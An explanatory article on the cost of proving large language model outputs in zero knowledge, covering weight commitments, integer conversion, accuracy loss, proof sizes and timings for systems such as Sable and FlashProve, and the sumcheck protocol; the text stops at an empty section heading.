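# What it costs to prove a large language model's output in zero knowledge

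## What a proof of inference shows and what it costs

A proof of inference is a cryptographic proof that a specific machine-learning model computes a given output from a given input. The model's owner can produce one without revealing the weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement being proved. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 27 studies from June 2017 to August 2025 and listed the heavy computing resources needed for proving among the main obstacles. For large language models, the systems that read and write text in chatbots, these resource demands largely determine whether anyone can use such a proof.

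Suppose two companies use AI agents, programs built around language models, to negotiate a supply contract. The seller's agent tells the buyer's agent that its model refuses any price below 40 euros a unit. If that is true, the buyer should stop pushing for a lower price. But a seller whose model would accept 35 has an incentive to send the same message and can do so just as easily, so the buyer learns little from it. The seller could prove its claim by handing over the model's weights, but the buyer could then run the model on offer after offer until it found the lowest price the model accepts. The seller needs a way to show that its model answers a given prompt with a refusal without revealing anything else about the model.

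Most of the research concerns a more ordinary customer, the client who pays for a named model over the internet. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, notes that such a client receives only text and cannot tell which model wrote it or whether the server cut the answer short. A signed receipt from the provider doesn't help much, because the signature comes from the party whose cheating the client wants to detect, as Song (2026), an independent researcher, points out in the preprint *FlashProve-Next*.

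### From commitment to verification

The model's owner, called the prover, first publishes a weight commitment, a short value that fixes the weights. Provers usually compute it with a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short string in such a way that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same result. The prover therefore can't swap the weights later. But with a plain hash, anyone who guesses the data can confirm the guess by hashing it and comparing the results. According to *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which describes proofs of training, a row of coarsely rounded weights has a small range of possible values, so an auditor who suspected a particular row could confirm it by recomputing the row's commitment. Mixing random numbers into the commitment prevents this and makes the commitment hiding, meaning that it reveals nothing about the weights.

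Everything that follows is relative to this commitment. If the seller publishes a new commitment on the morning of the negotiation, it may belong to a model the seller built for that negotiation. Solberg's verifier, the party that checks the proof, takes the commitment from a public registry and never from the server. When the weights are public, anyone can recompute the commitment and check it against the registry. When the weights are secret, the buyer needs another reason to rely on the commitment, such as its age or the track record of the model behind it.

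Next the prover runs an integer-only version of the model on the prompt, because a proof needs every rounding step to give the same result each time. The prover has to account for every intermediate value of the computation, together called the trace. For a text of 16,384 tokens (word fragments) and a model with 32 billion weights, Solberg's trace holds about 600 billion numbers.

The proof's arithmetic takes place in a finite field, the integers modulo a prime number. Modulo 7, for instance, 5 + 4 is 2, and 3 × 5 is 1, so 5 serves as "one third". Division by anything except zero works this way, without fractions. Sable uses the prime 2³¹ − 2²⁴ + 1, a little over two billion. The prover encodes the trace as polynomials over such a field, and the verifier tests them at random points. Two different polynomials of degree *d* in one variable agree in at most *d* places, so in a field with vastly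 more than *d* elements, a test at a single random point almost certainly exposes a false polynomial. Two billion points would leave too high a chance of missing one, so Sable draws the points from a larger field, of about 2¹²⁴ elements, built on top of the first.

In this form the proof is a conversation. The prover fixes some values, the verifier asks a random question, and the prover answers. The prover must fix the values first, because if it knew the question in advance, it could prepare a false answer to fit. The Fiat–Shamir transform, proposed in 1986, removes the conversation by having the prover compute each question itself, as a hash of everything it has sent so far. The prover still can't choose the questions, since altering any message changes the hash and every question after it. The verifier later recomputes the hashes to check them. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference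 of Models* (2025) uses this transform to produce a non-interactive proof for a version of the DeepSeek language model.

Hashing does let a cheat try again in private. Solberg bounds the chance of success by *Qε*, where *ε* is the error of the interactive proof at any one round and *Q* is the number of hashes the cheat computes. Sable's *ε* is 2⁻¹⁰³, so a cheat that computes 2⁶⁴ hashes, the number Song assumes, would succeed with probability at most 2⁻³⁹, or about one in 550 billion.

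The prover sends the verifier the output and the proof. The verifier runs the checking program on these, the prompt, and the weight commitment, then accepts or rejects the output without seeing the weights.

Soundness means that no efficient prover can convince a verifier to accept a false statement, except with negligible probability. This protects the verifier only for the statement as written. Solberg includes in the statement the rule for when the model stops writing, because without it the beginning of any valid answer would also count as a valid answer. A seller could then prove that the model wrote "we accept" and leave out the condition that followed.

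Zero knowledge protects the prover. The formal test uses a simulator, a program that knows only what the verifier is entitled to know. If the simulator can produce something that the verifier can't tell from a real proof, then the verifier learns nothing else from the real proof. Sable fails this test, and Solberg calculates how quickly its proofs leak the model's weights. Each proof reveals 153 randomly chosen pieces of every encoded column of weights, out of about 4.2 million (2²²), and any half of the pieces is enough to reconstruct the column. After *T* proofs, an observer holds an expected share of 1 − exp(−153*T*/2²²). That share reaches one half at roughly 19,000 proofs, so a company that served a secret model this way would in effect publish it.

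A zero-knowledge proof can still leak information. FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic released in November 2026, hides the model's weights but not its architecture. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), the company warns that the time a proof takes could reveal something about the weights. Song adds that if the prover sometimes fails for reasons that depend on hidden values, each failure also leaks information. The answer is public regardless, so a buyer who sees a proven refusal at 39 learns something about the seller's price.

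A zkSNARK, or zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge, is a short, easily checked zero-knowledge proof that needs no interaction. According to Lean's *ArkLib*, a page on formally verified proof systems, such a proof is typically far smaller than the computation behind it, and checking it takes much less work than running the computation again. "Of knowledge" means that the prover must hold the secret data that make the statement true. Song notes that the proof shows that the prover has a valid trace but does not show which machine computed it. This leaves a gap for the seller, because a proof that the committed model refuses 39 euros does not establish that the same model is making the offers.

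### What the prover has to prove

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of its input into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Qwen2.5-32B, Solberg's main test model, has 64 layers and 5,120 numbers per token. Most of the computation in a layer consists of matrix products, which multiply the lists by large tables of weights and add up the results. Matrix products are well suited to finite fields because they involve only multiplication and addition.

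In attention, the model scores each token against itself and every earlier token, then blends information from those tokens according to the scores. Softmax turns the scores *s*₁, *s*₂, … into positive shares that add up to one, using the formula exp(*sⱼ*) / Σ exp(*sᵢ*). Normalization rescales each token's list to keep its numbers in a workable range, which takes a square root and a division. Exponentials and roots have no direct counterpart in a finite field, so provers usually handle them by proving that each value appears in a precomputed table.

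The number of scores grows with the square of the text's length. In a text of 16,384 tokens, pairing each token with itself and every earlier token gives about 134 million pairs. Qwen2.5-32B computes a score for each pair in each of the 40 parallel "heads" in each of its 64 layers, for a total of about 340 billion scores. Sable's prover must commit to one value for every score, so attention accounts for more than half of the 600 billion numbers in the trace.

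A model can process all the tokens of its prompt at once, but it writes its answer one token at a time because each new token depends on the one before. On Solberg's hardware, the first token appears 1.30 seconds after a prompt of about 4,000 tokens, and each further token takes 37.4 milliseconds. The prover doesn't have to work one token at a time, because all the tokens are known once the answer exists. It can treat the prompt and answer as one text and prove a single pass over it.

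Some models use a mixture of experts, in which each layer holds many alternative blocks of weights and sends each token through a few of them. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts per layer and uses 8 for each token. A single token therefore uses only 3.3 billion of the model's 30.5 billion parameters, which are called the active parameters. The commitment has to cover all 30.5 billion, while the proof of the layers covers only the experts that the tokens select. This difference matters when interpreting claims about "a 400-billion-parameter model". Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, on which Anthropic tested FlashProve, has that many parameters but uses about 17 billion per token.

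### The costs to ask about

A buyer needs at least six numbers to judge a proof system, though claims about such systems usually lead with one. The table lists these numbers, with FlashProve as an example. FlashProve's figures are Anthropic's own measurements, as reported in Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), except for the accuracy figures, which Solberg gives. The H100 is a data-center graphics processor (GPU) made by Nvidia.

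| Cost | What to ask | FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| One-time setup | How long does the weight commitment take, and how many proofs does it serve? | About 39 minutes, for roughly 16 million requests |
| Prover time | On what hardware, and for how many tokens? | About 110 tokens per second on one H100 with 24 CPU cores |
| Prover memory | How much on the GPU, and how much in the host computer? | One 80 GB GPU and about 290 GB in the host |
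| Proof size | How much must the verifier download? | 18.78 MB for a 1,024-token request, plus 6.5 MB once for the commitment |
| Verifier time | On what machine? | About 17 seconds on 24 CPU threads, 21 on one |
| Lost accuracy | How often does the provable version differ from the original model? | Its top choice for the next token differs at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions in two sets of text |

Accuracy is the easiest of these to overlook, because it doesn't appear on a bill for computing time. The proof covers the integer version of the model, so a provider must either serve that version to its customers or accept that the proven answer will sometimes differ from the served one. One-time work is also easy to overlook. Solberg's timings exclude about 24 minutes of program compilation, needed once per machine and type of GPU. The paper states this, but other claims may leave out such work without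 saying so.

Overhead is the proving time divided by the time the same inference takes without a proof, so an overhead figure means little unless the baseline is known. Sable needs 92.5 seconds to prove a text of 4,096 tokens on Qwen2.5-32B. Solberg's own serving program computes the same text in 1.86 seconds, which gives an overhead of 50. SGLang, a widely used serving program, takes about 1.06 seconds with 8-bit floating-point numbers, which raises the overhead to about 90. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, Sable's reported overhead is only 17, mostly because Solberg's program is slow at generating text with that model. Measured against prompt processing alone, the overhead is 41. For FlashProve, Help Net Security reports an overhead per GPU of about 72, and about 94 at the heaviest load, compared with the serving program vLLM on eight H100s. This baseline is demanding, but fair for a company that would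 otherwise run vLLM.

Throughput and latency are easy to confuse, and a negotiator who confuses them may choose a prover that is too slow. A prover that collects 60 requests, works on them together and delivers all 60 proofs after ten minutes has a throughput of six proofs a minute, which could accurately be advertised as "ten seconds per proof". Its latency, the time each customer waits, is ten minutes. A second prover that takes requests one at a time and needs one minute for each has a sixth of the throughput, but it is the only one of the two that an agent can use if its counterpart will leave in two minutes.

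In real systems too, batching raises throughput but makes each request take longer. FlashProve reaches 110 tokens per second by proving 24 requests of 1,024 tokens together. Solberg puts the time for a batch at 223 seconds, far longer than the nine seconds that rate would suggest for a single request. Sable proves one text of 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds and four together in 253, so batching raises its throughput by almost half but makes the first customer wait nearly three times as long. The recipient then has to download and check the proof, which adds at least 17 seconds for FlashProve.

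### One output or a general fact

All these figures are for a single run of the model, but a buyer may care about something broader, such as whether the seller's model keeps to agreements. One proven answer is weak evidence of that. If the seller picks the prompt, it can try a thousand prompts and prove only the most flattering result. The buyer should therefore choose the prompt and, if the model samples words at random, also supply the number that fixes the randomness. Solberg points out that even then a server could refuse to answer until it receives a favorable number, so refusals need to be counted.

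Peng and colleagues use "verifiable testing" to mean proving that a committed model reached a stated score on a declared test set. The proof must cover every run that counts toward the score. At FlashProve's rate, proving a test of 1,000 questions with 1,024 tokens each would occupy one H100 for about 2.6 hours, not counting any work to prove that the seller marked the answers correctly. The seller can spread the runs over many machines and finish them before the talks begin. The result holds only for the questions in the set, and no number of runs can prove that a model never breaks an agreement.

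The weight commitment can link the two kinds of proof. If an evaluator has tested the seller's model and recorded its commitment, the seller need not repeat the test for the buyer. The seller proves one output under the same commitment, and the buyer can connect that output to the evaluator's results. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a workshop report, describes how proving which version of a model is running could let an auditor or user learn whether it is the one that third parties evaluated or a modified version to which the results no longer apply.

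## Preparing the model: replacing floating point with integers

A provider usually commits to a different version of a model for a proof than the one it serves. Language models normally run in floating point, which stores a number as a few significant digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation. Every operation rounds its result to the digits available, so the order of operations can affect the answer. BF16, the 16-bit format in which developers release many models, keeps eight significant binary digits, so it has no value between 256 and 258. Adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, because 257 rounds back to 256 each time, but adding the two 1s together first gives 258.

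A graphics processor sums thousands of products to get one entry of a matrix product, and it splits the additions among many units working in parallel. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) traces the order of these additions partly to the chip and partly to the software. Nvidia's A100 chip, for example, adds BF16 products in groups of eight. The software chooses the rest of the order according to the shape of the data, so a customer's result can change with the number of other requests in the same batch. Chip generations also differ in how they approximate exponentials and square roots.

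The differences are tiny, but when two tokens have nearly equal scores, a change in the last digit can decide which one the model outputs. The model generates one token at a time, so every later token then continues a different text. If a seller's model scores "we can" and "we cannot" almost equally, its answer might depend on how busy the server is.

When Cankaya kept the batch size, GPU type, software versions, number format and division of work among GPUs the same, repeated runs gave identical results down to the last bit, even on different physical cards. The exceptions were some integer-quantized models, whose code let parallel units add to the same total in whatever order they finished. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the GPU's results exactly on an ordinary processor. An auditor with the weights and a record of the conditions can therefore repeat a floating-point run and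 compare every bit.

The buyer in the negotiation doesn't have the weights and needs a proof instead. A proof of the same floating-point run would have to reproduce all the chip-specific rounding in a finite field. Solberg points out that the proof would first have to fix the order of every sum, which current GPU programs don't do. With integers, the order of addition doesn't change the total, and rounding happens only where the designer specifies it.

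### The conversion, step by step

Sable replaces the model with a function on integers that has at most one output for any input. An integer can represent a fraction by counting multiples of a fixed unit. Sable usually uses a unit of 1/1,024 for activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer, so 3.14159 becomes 3,217. It gives each activation 24 bits, enough to cover the range from −8,192 to 8,192 in steps of about 0.001.

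Matrix products use coarser, 8-bit numbers. Before each product, the program divides a token's whole list by the smallest power of two that brings every entry between −127 and 127, then rounds. For the list 300, −1,000, 45, the divisor is 8 and the result is 38, −125, 6. Multiplying back gives 304, −1,000, 48, so rounding has changed the first entry by 4 and the last by 3. The conversion program rounds the weights in a similar way beforehand, usually with one power of two for each column of the weight table. Since each list and each column has a single scale, the program can multiply and add plain integers and apply both scales afterwards in one step. That step takes little computation because dividing by a power of two only shifts the binary digits.

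One large entry can cause smaller entries in a list to be lost. If the list above also contained 100,000, the divisor would be 1,024, and both 300 and 45 would become zero. To prevent this, the conversion program first rotates the model's internal coordinates by a fixed random matrix, which spreads large values over many entries. In exact arithmetic, the rotation cancels out and the model's answers stay the same. The program then runs the model on 1,024 tokens of technical English to choose the remaining scales. For Qwen2.5-32B, these steps take less than four minutes on one GPU.

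The program uses lookup tables for functions it can't compute directly with integers. For softmax, it finds the highest attention score, subtracts each score from it, and looks up the difference *x* in a table of about 8.4 million (2²³) entries. Each entry is 1,024 × exp(−*sx*), rounded to the nearest integer, where *s* is a fixed scale. The highest-scoring token gets 1,024, and any token with less than 1/2,048 of that weight gets zero. The program then adds up the weights and divides each one by the total, using a second table that holds reciprocals. Another table covers SiLU, the function *x*/(1 + e⁻ˣ) that Qwen's layers apply between matrix products. Solberg recomputes any entry close to a rounding boundary with 60 digits so that the tables are identical on every machine.

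A prover can also avoid a table by supplying an answer and proving that it is correct. The DeepSeek conversion in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* does this for the square root in normalization. The prover supplies an integer *r* and proves that *r*² ≤ *Q* + 1 < (*r* + 1)², where *Q* is the average of the squared entries, rounded down. If *Q* + 1 is 30, *r* must be 5, because 30 lies between 5² = 25 and 6² = 36.

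Rounding, ties and random sampling also need exact rules. Sable generally rounds halves up, and if two tokens tie for the highest score, it picks the one with the lower vocabulary number. For random sampling, each token gets an integer weight of up to 4,096, and a hash of the agreed seed selects a point in the running total. Suppose three tokens have weights of 4,096, 2,048 and 1,024, which add up to 7,168. A random number 70% of the way through its range points to 5,017, which is past the first token's share but within the second's, so the model must output the second token. Tokens with less than about 1/8,192 of the top token's probability can never appear.

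Some inputs could still push a number out of its allowed range, in which case the integer function has no output and an honest prover stops. Solberg found no such input in 3.45 million tokens of real text or in 160 sequences designed to cause this failure. Someone who knows the weights could still search for one, and a buyer who doesn't know them can't check whether an out-of-range number is really why the prover stopped.

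### Keeping the numbers below the prime

Sable does arithmetic modulo the prime 2,130,706,433, so two sums in a matrix product that differ by a multiple of the prime are indistinguishable. Sable allows up to 2¹⁵ = 32,768 products of 8-bit integers in one sum, and each product is at most 127² = 16,129, so the total can reach 528,515,072, just under 2²⁹. Counting negative sums as well, the possible values span about half the prime, so no two of them coincide. If both factors were 10-bit integers, the total could reach 8.6 billion, about four times the prime, and different sums could coincide.

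Rounding gives a cheating prover the best opportunity to exploit modular arithmetic. Suppose the prover works in a small field, the integers modulo 101, and must show that 20 divided by 8 rounds to 3. It adds half the divisor to get 24, supplies the answer *c*, and proves that 24 − 8*c* is a remainder between 0 and 7. The correct answer, 3, leaves a remainder of 0. But 66 also passes, because 24 − 8 × 66 is −504, which equals 1 modulo 101. Eight values of *c* pass, one for each remainder, and the prover could continue the computation with any of them. Requiring *c* to lie between 0 and 12 leaves only 3, because 8*c* is then at most 96, which is too small to wrap around.

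Sable attaches bounds like this to every operation and proves them with table lookups. Solberg shows that, within these bounds, an equation that holds modulo the prime also holds for ordinary integers. Leaving out a single bound can let a forged proof pass. Suppose the squares of a list of numbers add up to 130,050. The normalization step allows the prover to multiply this sum by a power of two, and multiplying by 2¹⁴ gives the prime plus 32,767, which equals 32,767 modulo the prime. The prover could then normalize the list as if its squares added up to about 2, making the result roughly 255 times too large. When Solberg forged a normalization this way in a small test model, the verifier rejected the proof but accepted it once the bound was removed.

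Larger fields leave more room for the values in a computation. zkLLM, a 2024 system for models of up to 13 billion weights, and zkGPT, a 2025 system for the much smaller GPT-2, use primes of about 255 bits. No value in an honest computation comes near such a prime, so the designer can set much looser bounds. But arithmetic is slower, because a 255-bit number fills eight 32-bit words. Multiplying two such numbers by the schoolbook method takes 64 word multiplications, where Sable's basic field needs one. Published timings don't isolate this slowdown, because Sable and zkLLM ran on different GPUs and only zkLLM hides the weights. FlashProve uses a 64-bit prime, which leaves far more room than Sable's, and each number still fits in one 64-bit machine word.

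### What the conversion costs in accuracy

Solberg compared the integer versions of three models with their 16-bit originals. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token of a real text. A perplexity of 5 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. Agreement is the share of positions at which both versions give the same token the highest score. Both were measured on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions, and GSM8K of school mathematics problems. In each pair of numbers, the original model's result comes first.

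| Model | Perplexity | Agreement | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.151 → 5.580 (+8.3%) | 86.3% | 83.2% → 81.8% | 88.6% → 88.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.444 → 7.933 (+6.6%) | 82.4% | 81.8% → 80.4% | 93.9% → 92.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8.455 → 8.618 (+1.9%) | 88.7% | 79.6% → 78.0% | 92.7% → 91.4% |

Most of this loss comes from the way Sable makes the model provable, rather than from low precision itself. An ordinary 8-bit floating-point version of Qwen2.5-32B has a perplexity only 0.7% above the original's and matches the original at 95.5% of positions.

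The conversion changes the top choice at 13.7% of positions but lowers an exam score by only about one point. Many of the changes must be between tokens that were about equally good, because the share of next tokens that Qwen2.5-32B predicts correctly falls only from 62.0% to 60.4%. On a subset of MMLU questions, the conversion changed the gap between the two best answers by about two units on a logarithmic scale, equivalent to a factor of six to ten in the odds. The median gap was between 5.6 and 8.3 units. Solberg took these measurements before a late improvement to the Qwen3 conversions, but they suggest that clear decisions usually survive and narrow ones can flip, such as a negotiating agent's decision on an offer close to its limit.

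A model's behavior can also change with little effect on its benchmark score. On GSM8K, the integer version of Qwen3-32B began 527 of its 1,319 answers in a step-by-step style, compared with 92 for the original 16-bit model, but its score fell by only 1.7 points. An evaluator who tested only the 16-bit model would have missed this change.

Some of the lost accuracy can be recovered. Attention computes its scores by multiplying two lists, called queries and keys, which Sable rounds to 8 bits. Using 12 bits instead would remove 37% of the perplexity gap on Qwen2.5-32B, but the scores would then be too large for the exponential table, so each would need an extra rounding step. Solberg estimates that this would multiply proving time by 1.3 for a text of 4,096 tokens and by nearly 1.7 for one of 16,384. A more precise softmax brought no improvement. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, dividing the existing precision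 better between queries and keys removed 53% of the gap without adding work to the proof, and the table's figures already include that gain. Better calibration might therefore recover some accuracy before more bits are needed.

FlashProve's mismatch rates of 6.8% and 9.4%, also from WikiText-2, are lower than those of any of Sable's models. These figures don't show which conversion is better, because FlashProve's are for a different model, Llama 4 Maverick, and Solberg notes that its developers ran no task benchmark.

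### When the served reply does not match

Even a low mismatch rate per token makes an exact match unlikely over a long reply. If mismatches occurred independently at 6.8% of positions, a 100-token reply would match completely about once in 1,100 attempts. FlashProve's developers compared 192 stored replies from ordinary floating-point inference with their integer model's top choices. According to Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, none of the replies matched at every position. The developers only scored the replies and did not run the full cryptographic check on them, but an honest provider serving the floating-point model would have failed an exact-match test on all 192.

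FlashProve therefore offers a looser policy. The prover runs the integer model over a finished reply and shows that its tokens scored within set limits, even where other tokens scored higher. Ticong points out that acceptance depends on those limits and does not establish how the text was generated. Another model could have written it, or a person could have edited it, as long as the wording scores within the limits under the committed model. Suppose the seller's model scores "we cannot accept 39 euros" slightly higher than "we can accept 39 euros". If the limits admit second-ranked tokens, the seller could obtain a valid proof for either sentence. FlashProve also doesn't check the rule for when a reply ends, so a shortened reply passes as a complete one.

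Song proposes keeping the floating-point model and checking parts of its run. The server records the numbers that pass between blocks of the computation, and the prover later commits to them and proves a random selection of blocks. Each selected block must agree, within a rounding tolerance, with a reference result computed from that block's recorded inputs, so rounding differences can't build up from block to block. In tests on five models, all 1.85 million honestly computed blocks of matrix products passed, but these results are self-reported by an independent researcher in an unreviewed preprint.

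The tolerance for cheating is much wider. If a share *σ* of the work is wrong, *k* random samples all miss it with probability (1 − *σ*)ᵏ. With *σ* at one half and 105 samples, that is 2⁻¹⁰⁵, small enough to withstand 2⁶⁴ attempts. But the guarantee covers only errors that affect at least the chosen share of the work. Song acknowledges that at the default of one half, a provider could replace just under half the tokens of every response and still pass. Lowering the threshold to one tenth raises each set of 105 samples to 691 and makes the proof about 6.6 times as expensive. Song notes that a provider mixing two models this finely must keep both loaded and saves at most the chosen share of the cost, but at the default that is still nearly half. A provider with a motive other than saving money could change a single word, such as "cannot" to "can", and Song explicitly leaves such small changes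 to the output outside the guarantee.

A client who mainly fears that the whole model will be swapped for a cheaper one might accept one of these weaker statements. A buyer who relies on one decisive word needs an exact match, so the integer model itself has to write the offer. On Solberg's hardware, the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B generates 27.5 tokens per second for a single request, slightly more than the 25.3 of an 8-bit floating-point version, but its first token takes 1.24 seconds instead of 0.46. With 32 requests at once, it runs at 79% of the floating-point version's speed. For a seller running a single agent, the slowdown is minor compared with the loss of accuracy. The seller would also need its evaluator to test the integer version, because the 16-bit model's score is weak evidence of how the integer version will handle an offer near the limit.

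## Choosing a proof method: where the prover's work comes from

Once a model works entirely in integers, its owner has to choose how to prove the arithmetic. Research systems have taken two main approaches. EZKL and ZKML compile the whole model into a circuit for Halo2, a general-purpose proof system. zkLLM, zkGPT and Sable prove the matrix products with a method called sumcheck and most of the rest with table lookups. The older zkCNN, built for image-recognition networks, also used sumcheck but no lookup tables. Matrix products make up nearly all of a language model's arithmetic, so how a system proves them largely determines how big a model it can handle.

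### Compiling the model into a circuit

An arithmetic circuit is a fixed list of additions and multiplications in a finite field. Each operation takes its inputs from the original data or from earlier results. In the usual workflow, as Peng and colleagues describe it, a key-generation program processes the circuit once and outputs two public keys. The prover uses one key, the prompt and the secret weights to make a proof, and the verifier uses the other key to check it. Halo2 arranges the computation as a large grid of numbers, and the prover shows that the rows satisfy polynomial equations called constraints.

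With this route, one proof system can serve any program a compiler can turn into constraints. In its plain form, however, the circuit contains every multiplication the model performs. Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices takes a billion multiplications, a thousand for each of the million entries in the result. Wang (2026) reports in *NanoZK* that a single circuit for GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million weights, would have more than a billion constraints, and proving time grows slightly faster than the number of constraints. Memory can run out even sooner. In Wang's tests, EZKL exhausted a machine's 64 GB while compiling circuits for models narrower than GPT-2, in which each token is represented by 768 numbers.

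Wang's own system still uses Halo2 but gives each layer its own circuits. The prover commits to the numbers passed between layers, and the verifier checks that each layer's input matches the previous layer's output. The prover then needs memory for only one layer at a time, or can send the layers to different machines. But this doesn't remove any multiplications, and the constraints in attention still grow with the square of the model's width. On a 64 GB machine, Wang could prove a complete layer only up to a width of 128, a sixth of GPT-2's, so the figures for GPT-2 itself are projections.

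### Checking a matrix product at a random point

The other method works because checking a matrix product takes less work than computing it. Let *A* have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let *B* have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product *C* has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). To check *C*, a verifier picks a random list, say *r* = (3, 5), and tests whether *A*(*Br*) equals *Cr*. The first entry of *Br* is 5 × 3 + 6 × 5 = 45 and the second is 61. Multiplying *A* by (45, 61) gives (167, 379), which equals *Cr*, so the check passes. If the prover changes the 50 in *C* to 51, *Cr* becomes (167, 384), and the verifier rejects it.

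The prover must fix *C* before it learns *r*. Otherwise it could raise the 43 by 5 and lower the 50 by 3, and the errors would cancel, since 48 × 3 + 47 × 5 is still 379. If *r* is random, a wrong *C* passes with probability at most 1/|F|, where |F| is the number of elements in the field. For two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, this check takes about three million multiplications instead of a billion.

The buyer in the negotiation can't run this check, because it requires all the entries of *A*, *B* and *C*, and the weights are secret. Sumcheck reduces the claim about the whole product to a claim about one number from *A* and one from *B*. To do this, it extends each matrix beyond its actual rows and columns. Number the rows 0 and 1, and define row *x* as (1 − *x*) times row 0 plus *x* times row 1. Setting *x* to 0 or 1 gives the original rows, and any other value gives a blend of them. Columns work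 the same way. Row 2 of *A* is then −(1, 2) + 2 × (3, 4) = (5, 6), and column 3 of *B* is −2 × (5, 7) + 3 × (6, 8) = (8, 10). The blended entry of *C* in row 2 and column 3 is 100, which equals 5 × 8 + 6 × 10, just as for an ordinary entry of a product. In general,

*C*(*x*, *y*) = Σₖ *A*(*x*, *k*) *B*(*k*, *y*).

If even one entry of *C* is wrong, nearly all the blended entries are wrong too, so the verifier needs to check only one of them, chosen at random. Suppose it picks row 2 and column 3, and the prover claims that the entry is 100. For matrices this small, the sumcheck has a single round:

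1. The prover blends the two terms of the sum, using an unknown *t*. The list (5, 6) becomes 5 + *t*, and the list (8, 10) becomes 8 + 2*t*. Their product is *g*(*t*) = 40 + 18*t* + 2*t*², which the prover sends.
2. The verifier checks that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 40 + 60 = 100, the claimed total.
3. The verifier picks a random *t*, say 4, and computes *g*(4) = 144.
4. The prover shows that *A*'s entry in row 2 and column 4 is 9 and that *B*'s entry in row 4 and column 3 is 16. The verifier checks that 9 × 16 = 144.

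With 51 in place of 50, the blended entry of *C* would be 106. To reach that total, the prover would need a different polynomial, such as 43 + 18*t* + 2*t*². At *t* = 4 this gives 147 instead of 144, so the verifier rejects it. The false polynomial would pass only if it agreed with *g* at the chosen *t*, and the two agree at no more than two points.

Each round combines the remaining terms in pairs, halving their number, so a sum of 8,192 terms takes 13 rounds. With *n* rounds and polynomials of degree *d*, the verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most *nd*/|F|. For 13 rounds of degree 2 in Sable's larger field, the bound is 26/2¹²⁴, or about 2⁻¹¹⁹. Picking the entry of *C* at random adds an error of similar size.

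The prover starts from the model's output and works backward through its layers. At each layer, sumcheck reduces a claim about the layer's output to claims about its input and its weights. That input is the previous layer's output, so the prover can repeat the step until it reaches the prompt. The remaining claims are about the prompt, which the verifier knows, and the weights, which the commitment fixes.

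In this basic form, the messages reveal combinations of the secret weights, such as the 16 above. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) uses versions of sumcheck that hide this information, and describes the extra work as negligible. Sable sends its sumcheck messages unmasked.

### The work in one layer

Each layer of Qwen2.5-32B has a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately after attention has combined information across tokens. One of the block's weight matrices expands a token's 5,120 numbers to 27,648. Applying this matrix to 4,096 tokens takes 4,096 × 5,120 × 27,648, or about 5.8 × 10¹¹, multiplications.

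The sumcheck prover first combines the rows of the token matrix into one list and the columns of the weight matrix into another, which requires going through every entry of both matrices. The remaining rounds use only these two lists, which have 5,120 numbers each. For matrices with *m* × *k* and *k* × *n* entries, the added work is of order *mk* + *kn*. Here that is about 1.6 × 10⁸, some 3,600 times less than the number of multiplications in the product. The difference in time is smaller, because the prover works with large field elements, while the model runs on 8-bit integers that a GPU multiplies very quickly.

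Most of this work goes into blending the weights, and a shorter text doesn't reduce it. For a single token, the product takes 142 million multiplications, and the sumcheck still has to process 142 million weights, so it saves nothing. Long texts and batches spread this work over many tokens, but a short prompt with a short reply has few tokens to spread it over.

In *zkGPT*, Qu, Sun and colleagues identify the blending as the slowest part of the matrix protocol. The usual method takes up to about four multiplications per matrix entry. Their version skips the zeros that pad each matrix to a power of two and looks up precomputed multiples of small integers. This leaves roughly one addition per entry, which they estimate makes the blending nearly ten times faster.

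Because matrix products take so little work to prove, most of the prover's work lies in the steps between them: rounding, softmax, normalization and committing to the trace. Solberg's proof for 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B makes about 1.08 × 10¹¹ lookups, or about 26 million per token. Solberg also lists the lookups each kind of operation needs. Multiplying these out gives the following approximate counts per token for one layer.

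| Step | In a text of 4,096 tokens | In a text of 16,384 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding and SiLU in the feed-forward block | 166,000 | 166,000 |
| Exponentials in softmax | 84,000 | 330,000 |
| Other rounding in attention | 68,000 | 98,000 |
| Normalization and the rounding before it | 41,000 | 41,000 |
| Rounding the output of both blocks and adding it to the token's list | 51,000 | 51,000 |
| Total | 410,000 | 687,000 |

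For the shorter text, 64 layers at 410,000 lookups each come to 26.2 million per token, within 1% of the reported total. Lookup counts are only a rough guide to time. In Solberg's profile of one layer at 4,096 tokens, the softmax step took nearly as long as the feed-forward step (119 against 133 milliseconds), although it used about half as many lookups.

The prover also has to commit to about 83 billion numbers from the trace. Before building Sable, Solberg estimated proving time with a model in which committing to a number takes about 1.6 times as long as a lookup. By that estimate, the commitments and the lookups for 4,096 tokens take about the same time. The estimate is rough, since the finished prover took almost 2.5 times as long as the model predicted.

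Sable keeps the trace this small by leaving out numbers that follow from others. When a matrix product gives a large sum that the next step rounds, the prover commits only to the rounded result. The sumcheck already ties the large sum to the weights and the input.

Rounding adds a lot of work for the prover in other systems too. Qu and colleagues found that the range checks for rounding had become the bottleneck in their prover. They reduced the number of checks by merging neighboring roundings. For example, if one step divides by 8 and the next by 4, the prover can divide by 32 and round once.

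### Looking up values in a table

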